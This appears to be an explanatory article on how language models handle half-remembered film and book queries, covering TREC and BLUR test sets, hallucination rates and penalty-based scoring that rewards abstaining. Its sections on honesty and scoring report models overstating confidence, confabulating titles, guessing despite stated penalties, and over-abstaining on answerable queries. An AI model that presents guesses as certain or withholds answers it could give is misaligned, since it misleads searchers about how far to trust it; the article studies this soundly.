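# Calibrated honesty when language models answer vague, half-remembered queries

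## What a half-remembered query asks for and what an honest answer is

A half-remembered query is a request to identify a film, book, game, song or other item that the asker can describe, often with some details wrong, but cannot name. People used to ask friends, librarians and internet forums, and many now ask a large language model, the kind of program behind ChatGPT and Claude. The model may name the right item, name a real but wrong one, make up a title, or admit that it does not know. The honesty of its answer depends partly on which of these it does and partly on whether the confidence it expresses matches its chance of being right.

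One such query comes from a person who had come across a film clip on Facebook. The film was in black and white, and the person calls it an "unknown charlie chaplin sort of movie". Two people in a "horse or mule costume" run about while others try to catch them. They kick a few individuals, "probably guards", and get away on a bicycle, still in the costume. Arguello, Diaz and colleagues (2026), in *Overview of the TREC 2025 Tip-of-the-Tongue Track*, give the query together with its answer, *Another Fine Mess*, a Laurel and Hardy short from 1930. (TREC is a yearly series of shared tests for search systems.)

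The searcher (the person who asks the query) gives a good description, but some of it is false. *How Laurel and Hardy Filmed Another Fine Mess* (Silent Locations, 2015) describes an ending in which Stan and Ollie flee a mansion in a two-person wildebeest costume, commandeer a tandem bicycle and ride into a tunnel with the police behind them. The animal is a water buffalo in Laurel and Hardy Central's *Another Fine Mess* and a goat in a photo caption in the Silent Locations article, so the searcher's horse is an understandable mistake. The film also has sound, which most people wouldn't expect from "charlie chaplin sort of movie". The film's title misquotes Hardy's catchphrase, which was "another nice mess".

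### What searchers remember

Known-item search is search for a particular item that the searcher has met before. It is mostly easy when the searcher knows the title. *Tip of the Tongue Known-Item Retrieval* (Arguello, Ferguson and colleagues, 2021) studied the hard case, in which the searcher has experienced the item but "cannot recall a reliable identifier". The name comes from psychology. In *The "Tip of the Tongue" Phenomenon* (1966), Brown and McNeill read definitions of rare words to 56 students, who reported 360 moments when they felt sure they knew the word but couldn't produce it. In 233 of these, the student either recognised the word on hearing it or came up with the word they had been after, and 57% of the time they had guessed its first letter correctly.

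The borrowed name fits only loosely. Whoever saw that Facebook clip may never have known the title, in which case waiting won't bring it back. But both situations have a target, the one item that the searcher has in mind.

Arguello, Ferguson and colleagues took 1,000 of these requests from a forum called I Remember This Movie and labelled all 8,030 sentences with 34 codes, allowing several codes per sentence. Most of the material concerns the film itself. 51% of sentences described a character, 37% a scene and 27% an object. Only 5% mentioned the release date, which is the sort of fact people can look up in a film database.

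Searchers also describe when they saw the film (about 9% of sentences) and on what medium (5%), as with the clip on Facebook. These details are about the viewer, but a reader can sometimes use them to infer something about the film. One searcher had watched the missing film alongside *Hard Candy*, which puts the missing film's release at around 2005.

About 35% of sentences contained an expression of uncertainty such as "probably" or "I think", though the two coders agreed only moderately on which ones did (0.51 on a scale where 0 is chance and 1 is perfect agreement, against 0.77 for descriptions of characters). A small experiment by the same team suggests that these hedged sentences still help to find the film. The team ran 339 requests through a standard keyword search engine over Wikipedia plot descriptions, then deleted the hedged sentences and ran them again. Their percentages work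 out to 300 requests with at least one hedge, of which 40 had the right film in the top ten before the deletion and 32 after it. The difference of eight requests is small, but its direction makes sense because a hedged sentence can be partly right. The one with "probably guards" is wrong about the guards but right that the pair kick somebody.

Comparisons appeared in 3% of sentences. They help only a reader who knows what the target is being compared to, as with "charlie chaplin sort of movie" or a detective who looks "kinda like Kevin Bacon". Accounts of failed earlier searches were rarer, at 1.5%, and often turn into statements of what the target is not. In *Tip of the Tongue (TOT) Known-Item Retrieval Track*, Arguello, Bhargav and colleagues quote a searcher who remembered Bill Pullman in a comedy about a kidnapped girl and found nothing like it among his credits. Anyone who answers has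 to consider both that Pullman may never have been in the film and that the searcher may have missed it in the list.

If Pullman was not in the film, the query contains a misremembered detail, which is a statement that is false of the target. The search literature calls this a false memory. The 2021 scheme has no code for misremembered details and could hardly have one, because a coder who sees only the request cannot tell which parts are false. Arguello, Ferguson and colleagues cite an earlier count from Yahoo! Answers, which found false memories in 240 of 2,755 known-item questions, or about 9%. Most of those questions were about websites, so the figure may well be different for films.

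The forum figures cover only solved requests. The team kept only questions whose askers had confirmed an answer, because it could not establish that all the others referred to real films. A language model in everyday use also receives unsolved requests, including descriptions that blend two films or match none, and some of these have no correct title.

### Three claims in one title

The reply "*Another Fine Mess*" implies that a film with this title exists, that it fits the description, and that it is the one in the clip this person saw.

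Any filmography can settle whether the film exists. How well it fits the query is a matter of degree, and here the costume and the bicycle match but the horse and the guards do not. Whether it is the target depends on what was playing on somebody's Facebook page. Suppose a model can name four old comedies in which a costumed pair escapes on wheels, but has no way to choose among them. It can rate it as almost certain that each one exists and fits, but it should give each no more than about a one-in-four chance of being the target, and somewhat less if there may be a fifth film that it cannot name.

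From here on, confidence means the stated or computed probability that the named title is the target. It can never exceed the probability that the title exists, because the clip can't have come from a film that doesn't exist. It will usually also be lower than the probability that the title fits well, because several films can fit well but only one can be the target.

"Usually" is needed because people misremember details. *Another Fine Mess* is a remake of *Duck Soup*, a Laurel and Hardy film of 1927. The earlier film is silent, which fits the Chaplin comparison better, and its heroes escape on a stolen bicycle from forest rangers, who are arguably more like guards than policemen are. The animal costume counts against it, because the usual plot summary doesn't mention one. But if the query left out the costume, *Duck Soup* might well fit the description better, even if the person had seen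 a clip of *Another Fine Mess*. A model that accounts for how people misremember could then reasonably assign a higher probability to the later film being the target than to its matching every detail.

Only the searcher can confirm that a suggested answer is what they had in mind, and searchers often can. On the forums, a thread closes when the asker says that somebody has found the item. TREC's organisers built the same check into some of their test queries. An assessor looked at a picture of, say, an actor, reported recognising the person but not recalling the name, wrote a query, and then read the actor's Wikipedia page to confirm that this was who they had meant. Ordinary factual questions rarely allow this kind of check. Someone who asks what year a treaty took effect normally can't recognise the right year when they see it.

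Recognition has limits. In 127 of the 360 cases that Brown and McNeill recorded, the student rejected the word read out and never found the one they wanted. *Introduction and History of Research on Tip-of-the-Tongue States*, a chapter in a later book on the subject, adds that a yes-or-no test like this depends on how readily a person says yes, so researchers now tend to ask people to pick the word out from among distractors. The person with the Facebook clip, who called the film "unknown", may not recognize it from the title alone and would have to see the scene again, or at least read a description of it.

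### Error, lying and overconfidence

A model can give a wrong title and still be honest. *The MASK Benchmark* (2025), a test of whether AI systems lie, defines lying as making a statement that one believes to be false with the intent that the receiver accept it as true. *The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* (2026) similarly separates honesty from accuracy with the example of a football referee who passes on a linesman's mistaken offside call. The referee is honest, even though the call is not truthful. In the same way, a model that mistakenly believes the target is *Duck Soup* and says so is honest but wrong. A model that is undecided among four films but presents *Another Fine Mess* as certain misrepresents how sure it is, even though the title is right.

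*The Impossibility of Eliciting Latent Knowledge* points out that when an agent considers several answers possible, the question has several readings. "Which film is this?" might mean "Is there a film that you believe to be the one?" or "How likely is each film?" (A question about a number could also ask for the expected value, but titles can't be averaged.) A model with four equally likely candidates should answer no to the first question and list all four with their odds in answer to the second. Giving one title without qualification would not be an honest answer to either question.

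These definitions assume that one can find out what a model believes. They come from general work on honesty in AI, not from studies of half-remembered queries, and that work is divided about belief. *The MASK Benchmark* cites mounting evidence that models hold beliefs in a meaningful sense. *The Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2025) is more cautious. It says that researchers can sometimes read from a model's internal workings what it assesses as true, and that where they cannot, honesty is "operationally undefined". Most people who get a film title from a chatbot see only its words, so they cannot tell an honest mistake from a title produced to satisfy them.

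Calibration gets around part of this difficulty. A model is calibrated if its confidence matches how often it is right, so that about 70% of the answers it gives with 70% confidence are correct. Checking this requires many answers and a record of which were right, but doesn't require looking inside the model. Because calibration describes a whole batch of answers, a single reply to the bicycle query can't show whether the model is calibrated. Calibration is also not quite the same as honesty, since a model that accurately reports its 90% confidence but is right only half the time is honest but badly calibrated.

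Confabulation is producing a false answer fluently, as if from memory. It requires no intent to deceive, so it is not a lie in the sense above, but its delivery suggests a memory that does not exist. Brown and McNeill's students came close to it when, trying to recall *sampan*, a flat-bottomed boat, they produced "Saipan", "Siam" and "sympoon", which is not a word. They wrote these in a column for words of similar sound, so nobody could take them for the answer. A student who confidently gave "sympoon" as the boat's name would have been confabulating.

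### The possible answers

Any title a model offers is the right title, a wrong real title or an invented title. A wrong real title belongs to an existing item other than the target, as *Duck Soup* does here. An invented title belongs to no existing item, so the searcher has nothing to look up. A model can also name a real film and credit it with a scene it does not contain, for instance by saying that *Duck Soup* ends with two men in a horse costume. This may do more harm than a wrong title alone, because the searcher would rely on that description to check the answer.

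When a model answers with a title, how honest the answer is depends a good deal on how it presents the title. The model can also reply without naming one.

| Form of answer | For the bicycle query | Honest when | Misleading when |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flat title | "It is *Another Fine Mess*." | The model is nearly sure | The film is one of several live candidates |
| Labelled guess | "Perhaps *Another Fine Mess*, but I am not certain." | The label matches the model's confidence | The same label goes on every answer, sure or not |
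| List of candidates | *Another Fine Mess* and *Duck Soup*, with the likelier one on top | Each title is real and has a real chance | Filler pads the list, or the wording implies that the target must be on it |
| Question back | "Did the clip have sound?" | The reply would change the ranking | The model has no candidates and implies that it is close |
| Abstention | "I cannot identify this film." | No title stands out | The model has a strong candidate and withholds it |

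A labelled guess is probably the kind of answer people give each other most. Brown and McNeill describe how one of them, trying to recall the street where a relative lived, thought of Congress, Corinth and Concord and knew that all three were wrong. He then looked up the address, which was Cornish. If he had passed on the three names with a warning that they were wrong, his answer would have been honest and quite possibly useful to someone with a map.

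A model abstains when it answers that it cannot identify the item instead of naming one. This rules out a wrong title, but it can still be a bad answer. Over-abstention means abstaining on a query that the model would have answered correctly, and it is hard to spot from the answer alone because the title never appears.

An abstention can also be wrong about the model itself. A model answering closed-book, from its trained memory without search, may have stored the plot of *Another Fine Mess*. It may be able to recount the costume and the tandem when given the title, yet fail to produce the title when given the costume and the tandem. This is a recall failure, an error in which the model does not produce something it has stored. In that case, the model can truthfully answer "I cannot identify the film", but not "I have no information about any such film".

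## Test sets of half-remembered queries and how often systems find the item

To measure how often a system finds the target, researchers need queries with confirmed targets. They get these queries by collecting forum threads in which the asker accepted an answer, showing people pictures of things they recognise but cannot name, or having a language model write queries from Wikipedia pages.

### Solved forum threads

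Microsoft publishes the film requests from I Remember This Movie described in the previous section, and TREC has used them since its first shared task on half-remembered queries in 2023. Reddit's forum r/tipofmytongue has far more threads. In *'It's on the tip of my tongue'* (2022), Bhargav, Sidiropoulos and Kanoulas used simple rules instead of human labelling to pair 15,000 film and book requests from the forum with their answers. TOMT-KIS, a later and less filtered collection from the same forum, has 1.28 million questions. *Tip of the Tongue Query Elicitation for Simulated Evaluation* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2025) reports that only 47% of them have an identified answer.

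WhatsThatBook contains 14,441 requests and answers from the book site Goodreads. Mukhopadhyay, Ghosh and Chatterjee note in *Single-Turn LLM Reformulation Powered Multi-Stage Hybrid Re-Ranking* that its queries average 156 words, compared with 7 to 20 in ordinary search tests. The set includes cover images because people often remember a book's cover better than its plot.

These queries have the great advantage of coming from people who really wanted the answer, but they are not a fair sample of what people ask a chatbot. Mukhopadhyay and colleagues note that people often turn to a forum only after search engines have failed, which makes forum requests harder than average. Keeping only the solved requests makes the set easier, and nobody knows how far the two effects cancel out. Films, books, games and music also dominate, and when He and colleagues searched r/tipofmytongue by hand for queries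 about landmarks, they found only 22.

### People who recognise a picture but not its name

To get queries about other subjects, He and colleagues built an interface that puts people into the tip-of-the-tongue state. NIST, the US standards agency that runs TREC, hired seven contractors to use it in a four-phase procedure.

1. The interface shows a film still, a landmark or a celebrity and asks whether the person recognises it. If not, it shows another picture.
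2. It asks whether the person can recall the name. Anyone who can types it in and skips to the last phase.
3. Anyone who cannot writes a query. A progress bar stays red below 200 characters, then turns yellow, and goes green at 300.
4. The interface shows the Wikipedia page, and the person says whether this is what they had in mind.

People were shown pictures about 14,900 times. They recognised 2,182 pictures and could not name 884 of those. They wrote 777 queries and confirmed the target for 584 of them. For another 181, the page was about something other than what the writer had in mind. Landmarks had the worst results, with 61 targets rejected and 57 confirmed.

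The recall phase also incidentally provides a rough human benchmark. People typed in 1,293 names, of which 235 were wrong, and said 884 times that they couldn't recall the name. So when they failed to produce the right name, they gave a wrong one about 21% of the time. This is at most a loose comparison for a language model, because people were naming pictures in front of them, which is easier than working from a stranger's description.

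TREC 2025 used 150 of these queries. One, whose answer is Jerry O'Connell, describes an actor who appears in commercials, possibly for casinos, and on a talk show that is "not the talk show with whoopi goldberg i'm pretty sure". The queries read like real ones, but their writers had seen the picture moments before, so their memories had not had years to become distorted. The pictures came only from the most viewed fifth of the eligible Wikipedia pages, because people would rarely recognise anything more obscure.

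### Queries written by a language model

The third method needs no human searcher. He and colleagues pick a film, place or person, have GPT-4o condense its Wikipedia page into two paragraphs, and then have the same model write a forum post as someone who has forgotten the name. The prompt asks for about 200 words and gives seven compulsory rules, including one to express doubt, and seven optional ones. Adding "a few incorrect or mixed-up details" is optional, so some of these queries may contain no misremembered details. If the name appears in the text, the program retries up to three times, then drops the item.

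The results can sound odd. One query from TREC 2025 seeks a cheese whose aroma while cooking was "kind of like a hug from a long-lost friend". (It is Metton.)

To check whether such queries can stand in for real ones, the team ran 40 search systems on both kinds, with the same targets, and compared the two rankings of the systems. They measured agreement with Kendall's tau, which is the share of system pairs that both rankings put in the same order minus the share that they put in opposite orders. Tau is 1 for identical rankings and about 0 for unrelated ones. For films, the final prompt reached 0.76 when the team scored systems by reciprocal rank, so roughly 88% of the pairs were in the same order in both rankings. With an earlier prompt, including the Wikipedia summary raised tau from 0.15 to 0.46.

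This is decent evidence for a limited claim. The team created some of the 40 systems by deliberately damaging search models, resetting part of their weights. Almost any set of queries would rank those systems near the bottom, which makes a high tau easier to reach. More importantly, tau doesn't measure how difficult the queries are. If every system found twice as many targets with synthetic queries as with real ones, the two rankings would still match perfectly.

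In *Hedge Removal, Query Drift, and the Simulation Gap in Tip-of-the-Tongue Retrieval*, Sotic and Kamps tested BM25, a standard keyword method that scores a page by the words it shares with the query and gives rare words more weight. BM25 put the target in its top ten for 11% and 15% of queries in two sets of film requests written by people, compared with 43% in a set of mostly model-written queries.

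Sotic and Kamps then deleted every occurrence of about 120 hedging expressions, such as "maybe" and "I believe", from the queries. The success rate rose from 43% to 52% on the synthetic set and from 17.4% to 18.2% on the TREC 2025 test set, though the second increase could easily be chance. Deleting whole hedged sentences, a more drastic change, made results worse in the 2021 film study. Many of the synthetic queries had more than 12 hedges, while most of the 2025 test queries had five or fewer. They conclude that heavy hedging is an artefact of the language model and that teams who tune their systems on such text risk fitting them to the model's habits.

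The warning is sound, but they draw too clean a contrast between human and synthetic queries. They treat the 2025 test set as human, although language models wrote 300 of its 622 queries. Since most queries in that set have few hedges, many of the model-written ones must too, so heavy hedging in synthetic queries seems to depend on the prompt. The synthetic set also covers landmarks and celebrities, which may be easier to find than films. Query style matters for work on honesty too, because a model might reasonably become less confident when the searcher sounds unsure. Confidence measured on queries full of "maybe" may therefore not carry over to real ones.

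A successor project, *Multilingual and Domain-Agnostic Tip-of-the-Tongue Query Generation for Simulated Evaluation* (He, Kim and colleagues, 2026), extended the method to other languages, producing 5,000 queries each in English, Chinese, Japanese and Korean. Agreement with real queries was good for Chinese and Korean, with an average tau of 0.62 to 0.75 for the chosen prompts, and weaker for Japanese, at 0.52 to 0.54.

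### How TREC scores a ranked list

A search system at TREC returns a ranked list of up to 1,000 Wikipedia articles rather than a single title, and its score depends on how high the target ranks. Suppose a system ranks *Duck Soup* first, some other comedy second and *Another Fine Mess* third for the bicycle query from the previous section.

Reciprocal rank is one divided by the target's position, here 1/3. NDCG (normalized discounted cumulative gain) falls more gently. Its general formula adds up credit for all relevant documents, with less credit further down, and divides by the best possible total. With a single target at position *r*, it reduces to

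NDCG = 1 / log₂(*r* + 1)

When a query has one correct item, NDCG is 1/log₂(position + 1), so an item in third place scores 1/log₂ 4, or 0.5. Reciprocal rank is 1/position. Both measures give 1 for first place and 0 if the item is missing. At position 1,000, reciprocal rank is 0.001, but NDCG is still 0.10. TREC's official measure, NDCG@1000, counts only the first 1,000 results. TREC averages the scores over all queries.

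### What systems found at TREC 2025

The 2025 test had 622 queries: 172 film requests from the Microsoft set, the 150 prompted by pictures, 150 written by Llama 3.1 8B (a small open model from Meta) and 150 written by GPT-4o. The queries covered 53 kinds of thing, including clouds and cheeses, and systems searched about 6.4 million Wikipedia articles. Nine teams, including the organisers, submitted 32 runs, each a system's complete set of ranked lists. The table gives selected results from the overview by Arguello and colleagues.

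| Run | NDCG@1000 | Mean reciprocal rank | Target in top 1,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best run, from Ricoh's laboratory in Beijing | 0.68 | 0.63 | 91% |
| Best run from the second-placed team, DS@GT | 0.41 | 0.37 | 66% |
| Titles suggested by a Gemini model, from DS@GT | 0.30 | 0.28 | 35% |
| Better BM25 baseline | 0.17 | 0.11 | 49% |
| Weaker BM25 baseline | 0.10 | 0.07 | 27% |
| Baseline that compares meanings instead of words | 0.05 | 0.02 | 27% |

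Ricoh's four runs took the top four places, well ahead of the next team. The best run's lists included 91% of the targets, but its NDCG was 0.68 because NDCG gives less credit for targets ranked lower. The averages don't show exactly how many targets it ranked first, but its reciprocal rank of 0.63 puts that share between about 35% and 63%. A chatbot that gave only the run's top title would therefore have been wrong on at least 37% of the queries.

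*SRCB at TREC 2025* (Li, Zhang and colleagues) describes the Ricoh system. A language model, DeepSeek-V3, first reduces the query to a list of cues. A second model converts the cues and every article into vectors, lists of numbers that represent meaning, and picks the 2,000 articles whose vectors are closest to those of the cues. A third model reorders these articles. Separately, a language model suggests up to ten Wikipedia titles from memory, and the system inserts them into the list. For films, DeepSeek-V3 then reorders places two to ten, and GPT-5 reorders the top four.

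The step that relies on the model's memory made little difference, since the search had already found most of what the model could recall. The team's simplest run, which skipped this step, had the target in its lists for about 557 of the 622 queries. The next run, which included it, had the target for about 563, and NDCG@1000 rose from 0.65 to 0.67.

*DS@GT at TREC TOT 2025* (2026) also combines several searches, then uses Gemini 2.5 Flash for the final ranking. The same team entered another run that is closer to how people use a chatbot. According to NIST's description, the team asked a model for up to 20 Wikipedia titles per query and matched the titles to articles. The target was among them for 35% of queries. This is one of the few TREC results that give evidence of what a language model can recall closed-book, though the model had up to 20 guesses per query.

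The film requests from the forum were the hardest group on average, and the picture-prompted queries included the most easy ones. The systems ranked in much the same order on synthetic and forum queries (tau of 0.85). Their order on the picture-prompted queries, all written by humans, matched the forum order less closely (0.70). This supports using synthetic queries to compare systems.

For 2026 the task has moved to NTCIR, a Japanese series of shared evaluations, where it covers the same four languages as the new synthetic queries. Participants still submit a ranked list for each request. The NTCIR conference is scheduled for 8–10 December 2026 in Tokyo.

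### BLUR and its one final answer

*Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections* (Kannappan, CH-Wang and colleagues, 2025) introduces BLUR, a test that comes closer to what a person wants from an assistant. It has 573 queries, and the system must give one answer to each. About a quarter of the queries come with a file, such as a sketch or a sound clip, and about 30% involve a language other than English. In one query, somebody recalls a book from 2017 whose cover shows a snowman looking over some mountains, and one other title by the same author. The book is *Hho the Snowman: The Great Journey*.

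Each query involved a writer and a validator. The writer described an item whose name they had struggled to recall, then had to find it. The validator tried to identify the item using only the description and a web browser. If the validator found the same item, the researchers kept the query. Otherwise, they showed the validator the right answer and the writer's search steps, and kept the query only if the validator accepted the correction and could explain the mistake.

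Validators found the right item at the first attempt for 98% of BLUR's queries. That figure is high partly because the set leaves out items that the writer never found and, most likely, descriptions too vague for a stranger to use. Validators also sometimes spent more than 20 minutes on one query. The result shows that patient people with a browser can solve BLUR's queries, but it doesn't measure how often people can identify what others half remember in general.

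The best system, a Hugging Face agent running on Claude 3.5 Sonnet, scored 56%, and OpenAI's browsing agent Operator scored 54%. OpenAI's o1, working from memory alone, scored 49%. Typing the query into a search engine and reading the first page of results gave the answer 4% of the time. Systems did worst on queries about places. Kannappan and colleagues suggest that the internet has many accounts of a film's plot but seldom describes what stands opposite a particular bank in Ibadan, so models have less to draw on for places.

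These scores are all from early 2025 and are now outdated. The leaderboard, Patronus AI's *Browsing Lost Unformed Recollections*, lists the same systems with the same scores. Results on related tasks suggest that systems have improved a lot since then. In *BrowseComp-Plus* (2025), which tests hard factual questions that require many searches but are not half-remembered, GPT-4.1 answered 35% correctly and GPT-5 answered 70% with the same search tool. *Can Agents Win the Video Browser Showdown?* (2026) tested a more similar task, in which AI agents looked for particular video clips from written descriptions. The agents solved nine of 11 tasks in each of three attempts, and on eight of the nine tasks that human experts also solved, at least one attempt beat the fastest expert. Eleven tasks is a small sample, and the descriptions did not come from people whose memories had faded. Still, a current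 agent would very probably score far above 56% on BLUR.

### Forum threads in training data

A solved thread is a public web page with the question at the top and the answer below it. If that page was in a language model's training data, the model may give the right title by reproducing the thread's answer rather than by identifying the film from the description. Its results would then overstate how well it handles half-remembered queries, and perhaps how well calibrated it is, since its answers would tend to be both confident and correct.

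TREC's organisers warned teams not to train on the Microsoft set or the forum behind it, apart from the training queries they had supplied. They also asked each team whether it was completely confident that nobody had used such data, even in the original training of the models it built on. Only 11 of the 32 runs came with that assurance, and two of those were the organisers' own baselines. The winning run's answer, recorded in NIST's *scrb-tot-04* (2025), is "no". That answer doesn't amount to an admission of cheating, because companies that train large models rarely disclose their data in enough detail for anyone to say yes. The Ricoh team openly trained on Reddit threads, which the rules allowed.

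It is hard to say how much this inflates the scores. The forum queries were the hardest group, harder than the new ones, which suggests that leaked threads were not a large help. But the forum queries might have been even harder without the leak, and many of the runs made little or no use of a large model's memory. A cleaner test would compare a model's success on old threads with its success on requests posted after its training ended.

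BLUR has better protection. Its queries are newly written, and the researchers published only 100 of them with answers, released another 250 without answers, and kept the other 223 private. A model may still have read about the items themselves, and this is as it should be, because a model that has never read about a film cannot recognise it from a description.

### Why these scores say little about honesty

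None of these scores measures whether a system can recognize when it has failed to identify the item. At TREC, a wrong title lowers the score only by taking a place the target could have had. A list with the target first and 999 irrelevant articles after it gets full marks. A system that can't identify the target should still submit 1,000 guesses, because even the last position earns a little credit. An empty list scores zero, the same as a full list without the target, so systems have no reason to abstain.

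The test also doesn't show when a model invents titles. Participants submit the identification numbers of Wikipedia articles, so a title that belongs to no article cannot appear in a list. Li and colleagues match each title their language models suggest to an article in the collection, and DS@GT's list of 20 titles went through a similar step. That run missed the target for 65% of queries, and each miss scores the same whether the model named 20 real but wrong items or made up half of them.

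BLUR does work with plain titles, but its standard prompt tells the system to end with "Final Answer:" and a short string, and Kannappan and colleagues report only how often that string is right. A wrong real title, an invented title and a reply that the system can't answer all count as failures. Perplexity's search assistant and Microsoft Copilot both scored 27%. Perplexity's assistant searched only once per query and said it could not answer when the documents it found did not contain the answer. If Copilot named a title every time, the searcher would have been worse off with Copilot, but the results don't show whether it did.

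The most serious gap is that most of these test sets include only queries whose answers are known. TREC's collection of articles contains the target of every query, BLUR's writers had to find the item before a query could qualify, and the forum sets that pair requests with answers leave out unsolved threads. *Tip-of-the-Tongue Search in the Wild*, which Bogers and colleagues published in 2026 and the research group NERDS summarises, is an exception because it compares solved requests with unsolved ones. When every query has an answer, a system that never abstains can in principle be right every time, and every abstention is a missed chance to answer correctly. Such sets can show whether a model abstains too often, if someone records the abstentions, but not whether it abstains when there is no right answer to give.

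Adding the unsolved threads back in would not be enough to fill this gap, because an unsolved request may describe a real film that nobody recognised, or the asker may have got the right answer and never confirmed it. Removing the target article from the collection makes a query unanswerable for a search engine, but a language model may still be able to name the film from its training data. Model-written queries are more promising, because the same kind of prompt could start from the plot of an invented film, although somebody would have to check that no real film happens to fit it. Another possible source is the 181 picture-prompted queries whose writers rejected the Wikipedia page. Each describes something the writer had in mind but could not name, and no one has identified it.

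## Scoring correct answers, wrong answers and admissions of doubt

Suppose two models answer the same 100 half-remembered queries, each with a known target. Model A names a title every time and gets 60 right and 40 wrong. Model B gets 50 right and 10 wrong, and abstains on the other 40. Which model did better depends on the scoring rule.

| Score | Calculation | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|---|
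| Accuracy | right ÷ all queries | 60% | 50% |
| Accuracy when answering | right ÷ (right + wrong) | 60% | 83% |
| Hallucination rate | wrong ÷ (wrong + abstentions) | 100% | 20% |
| Penalised score, 1 point off per wrong title | right − wrong | 20 | 40 |
| Penalised score, 3 points off per wrong title | right − 3 × wrong | −60 | 20 |

Model A leads on accuracy, but Model B leads on every other measure. B gives 10 fewer right answers than A and 30 fewer wrong ones, so the choice between them depends on the penalty for a wrong title. With a penalty of a third of a point, both score about 47, and with any larger penalty B scores higher.

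Researchers usually call a plausible falsehood from a language model a "hallucination", and they calculate the hallucination rate in at least three ways. *MedMemoryBench* (2026), a test of memory in healthcare assistants, uses the formula in the table, which gives A a rate of 100% for its 40 wrong titles. *HalluScore* (2026) divides by all responses, which would give A 40% and B 10%. When *KGHaluBench* (2026) checks whether a model has described the right thing at all, it leaves abstentions out of the denominator, which would give A 40% and B 17%.

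The version in the table is the share of wrong answers among the queries where a model fails to give the right title. It is useful here, but it means little without the model's accuracy next to it. A model that always answers has a rate of 100% even if it is wrong just once in 100 queries. A model with 10 right answers, 45 wrong ones and 45 abstentions has a rate of 50%, although it misleads searchers 45 times as often.

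### When a guess pays

Let *p* be the model's confidence in its best title. If a right title earns 1 point, an abstention earns 0 and a wrong title loses *L* points, the average score for answering is

*p* − (1 − *p*) × *L*

This is above 0, the score for abstaining, when *p* is greater than *L* / (1 + *L*). That value is the break-even confidence, *t*. Turning the formula round gives the penalty that goes with any chosen break-even confidence:

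*L* = *t* / (1 − *t*)

The penalty for a wrong answer is 1 at *t* = 0.5, 3 at *t* = 0.75 and 9 at *t* = 0.9. With a penalty of 3, the expected score from answering is 0.8 − 0.6 = 0.2 points for a model that is 80% sure. For a model that is 70% sure, it is 0.7 − 0.9 = −0.2, so that model should abstain. With a penalty of 9, Model A scores −300 and Model B scores −40, so a model that abstained on every query would outscore both.

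The tie at a third of a point fits the same rule, because a penalty of 1/3 corresponds to a break-even confidence of 25%. Suppose B is A with an instruction to abstain on the 40 queries where it is least sure. A got 10 of those 40 right, or 25%, so guessing on them is worthwhile only if the break-even confidence is below 25%.

Papers use different scales for this rule. *Why Language Models Hallucinate* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2025) uses a penalty of *t* / (1 − *t*) for a wrong answer, though it misprints the value at *t* = 0.75 as 2 instead of 3. Its later version, *Evaluating large language models for accuracy incentivizes hallucinations* (Kalai, Nachum and colleagues, 2026), mostly gives 1 point for a right answer, 0 for a wrong one and *t* for abstaining. *Can Language Models Learn When to Abstain?* (Terven, Córdova-Esparza and colleagues, 2026) gives 1 − *t*, −*t* and 0 for the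 same three outcomes. At *t* = 0.75, Model B scores 20, 80 and 5 on these scales, respectively, and Model A scores −60, 60 and −15. The ranking of the models and the break-even confidence are the same on all three scales, but the raw scores aren't comparable across papers.

Kalai and colleagues also want each question to state the penalty for a wrong answer. If the test hides the penalty, a model tuned to guess readily will score better when the penalty is small, and a more cautious model will score better when it is large. If the penalty is stated, a single model can do best at every penalty level by answering exactly when its chance of being right exceeds the threshold set by the penalty. They call this behavioural calibration. A tester can check it by asking the same questions at several thresholds, without asking the model for a percentage.

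In February 2026 Kalai and colleagues tried this with Gemini 3 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Opus 4.5 on SimpleQA, a set of 4,326 short factual questions. All four models abstained more as the threshold rose, but at penalties of 3 and 9 they still answered too often and scored below zero, even though they had been told the penalty.

Searchers rarely say how much a wrong answer would matter to them. For a half-remembered film, the right penalty for a wrong title is probably small, because the searcher can often watch a trailer and reject it within a minute. A guess with a 30% chance of being right may therefore be well worth making, provided the model labels it as a guess. Someone about to order an expensive out-of-print book based on the answer would want much more than 30%. Since no single penalty suits both people, it makes sense to report results at several penalties.

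### Why common tests reward guessing

Accuracy scoring has no penalty for wrong answers, so the break-even confidence is zero. A model that gives *Another Fine Mess* a 5% chance can expect 0.05 points for naming it and nothing for abstaining. Kalai and colleagues prove the general result. If a grader gives 1 point for a right answer and 0 for anything else, and some answer must be right, then at least one answer has a chance above zero, and naming it has a higher expected score than abstaining.

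The proof depends on some answer being right. If a searcher has blended two films into one, guessing any title and abstaining both score 0. A model that assigns any probability to a real match should still guess. OpenAI's *Why language models hallucinate*, a summary of the work for general readers, points out that accuracy will never reach 100% because some questions have no findable answer. Better models alone therefore won't remove the problem.

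Kalai and colleagues examined how ten tests that appeared on four prominent leaderboards in mid-2025 grade "I don't know". The tests cover science (GPQA), general knowledge (MMLU-Pro), mathematics (Omni-MATH and the hardest level of MATH), reasoning (BBH and MuSR), following instructions (IFEval), programming (SWE-bench), expert questions (Humanity's Last Exam) and replies to real chat requests (WildBench). Nine give it no credit. WildBench may give some, because a language model grades the replies from 1 to 10. But its instructions assign 3 or 4 to an unhelpful reply and 5 or 6 to a fair reply with factual errors or hallucinations, so an honest abstention could still score below a confident mistake.

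The survey covered only ten tests, chosen for prominence, so it is better evidence of what developers compete on than of testing as a whole. HELM, the collection behind one of the leaderboards, has hundreds of tests, and some accept "I don't know". Penalties for wrong answers have also become more common since the survey. *AA-Omniscience* (2025) deducts a point for each wrong answer, and Kalai and colleagues cite a similar "net score" in Anthropic's 2026 report on Claude Opus 4.6. None of the ten tests uses half-remembered queries. BLUR does, but it also counts an abstention as a failure.

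Two real models show the same reversal as A and B. On SimpleQA, OpenAI's o4-mini answered 20.6% of the questions correctly and 76.8% wrongly, and gave no answer to the rest. GPT-5-mini answered only 16.0% correctly, but it answered 20.8% wrongly and gave no answer to 63.2%. o4-mini was more accurate, but with a penalty of 1 for each wrong answer, it scores about −56 per 100 questions and GPT-5-mini about −5. When the prompt told both models to guess, GPT-5-mini was more accurate, at 21.8% against 20.2%, so its lower accuracy before had come from abstaining rather than knowing less.

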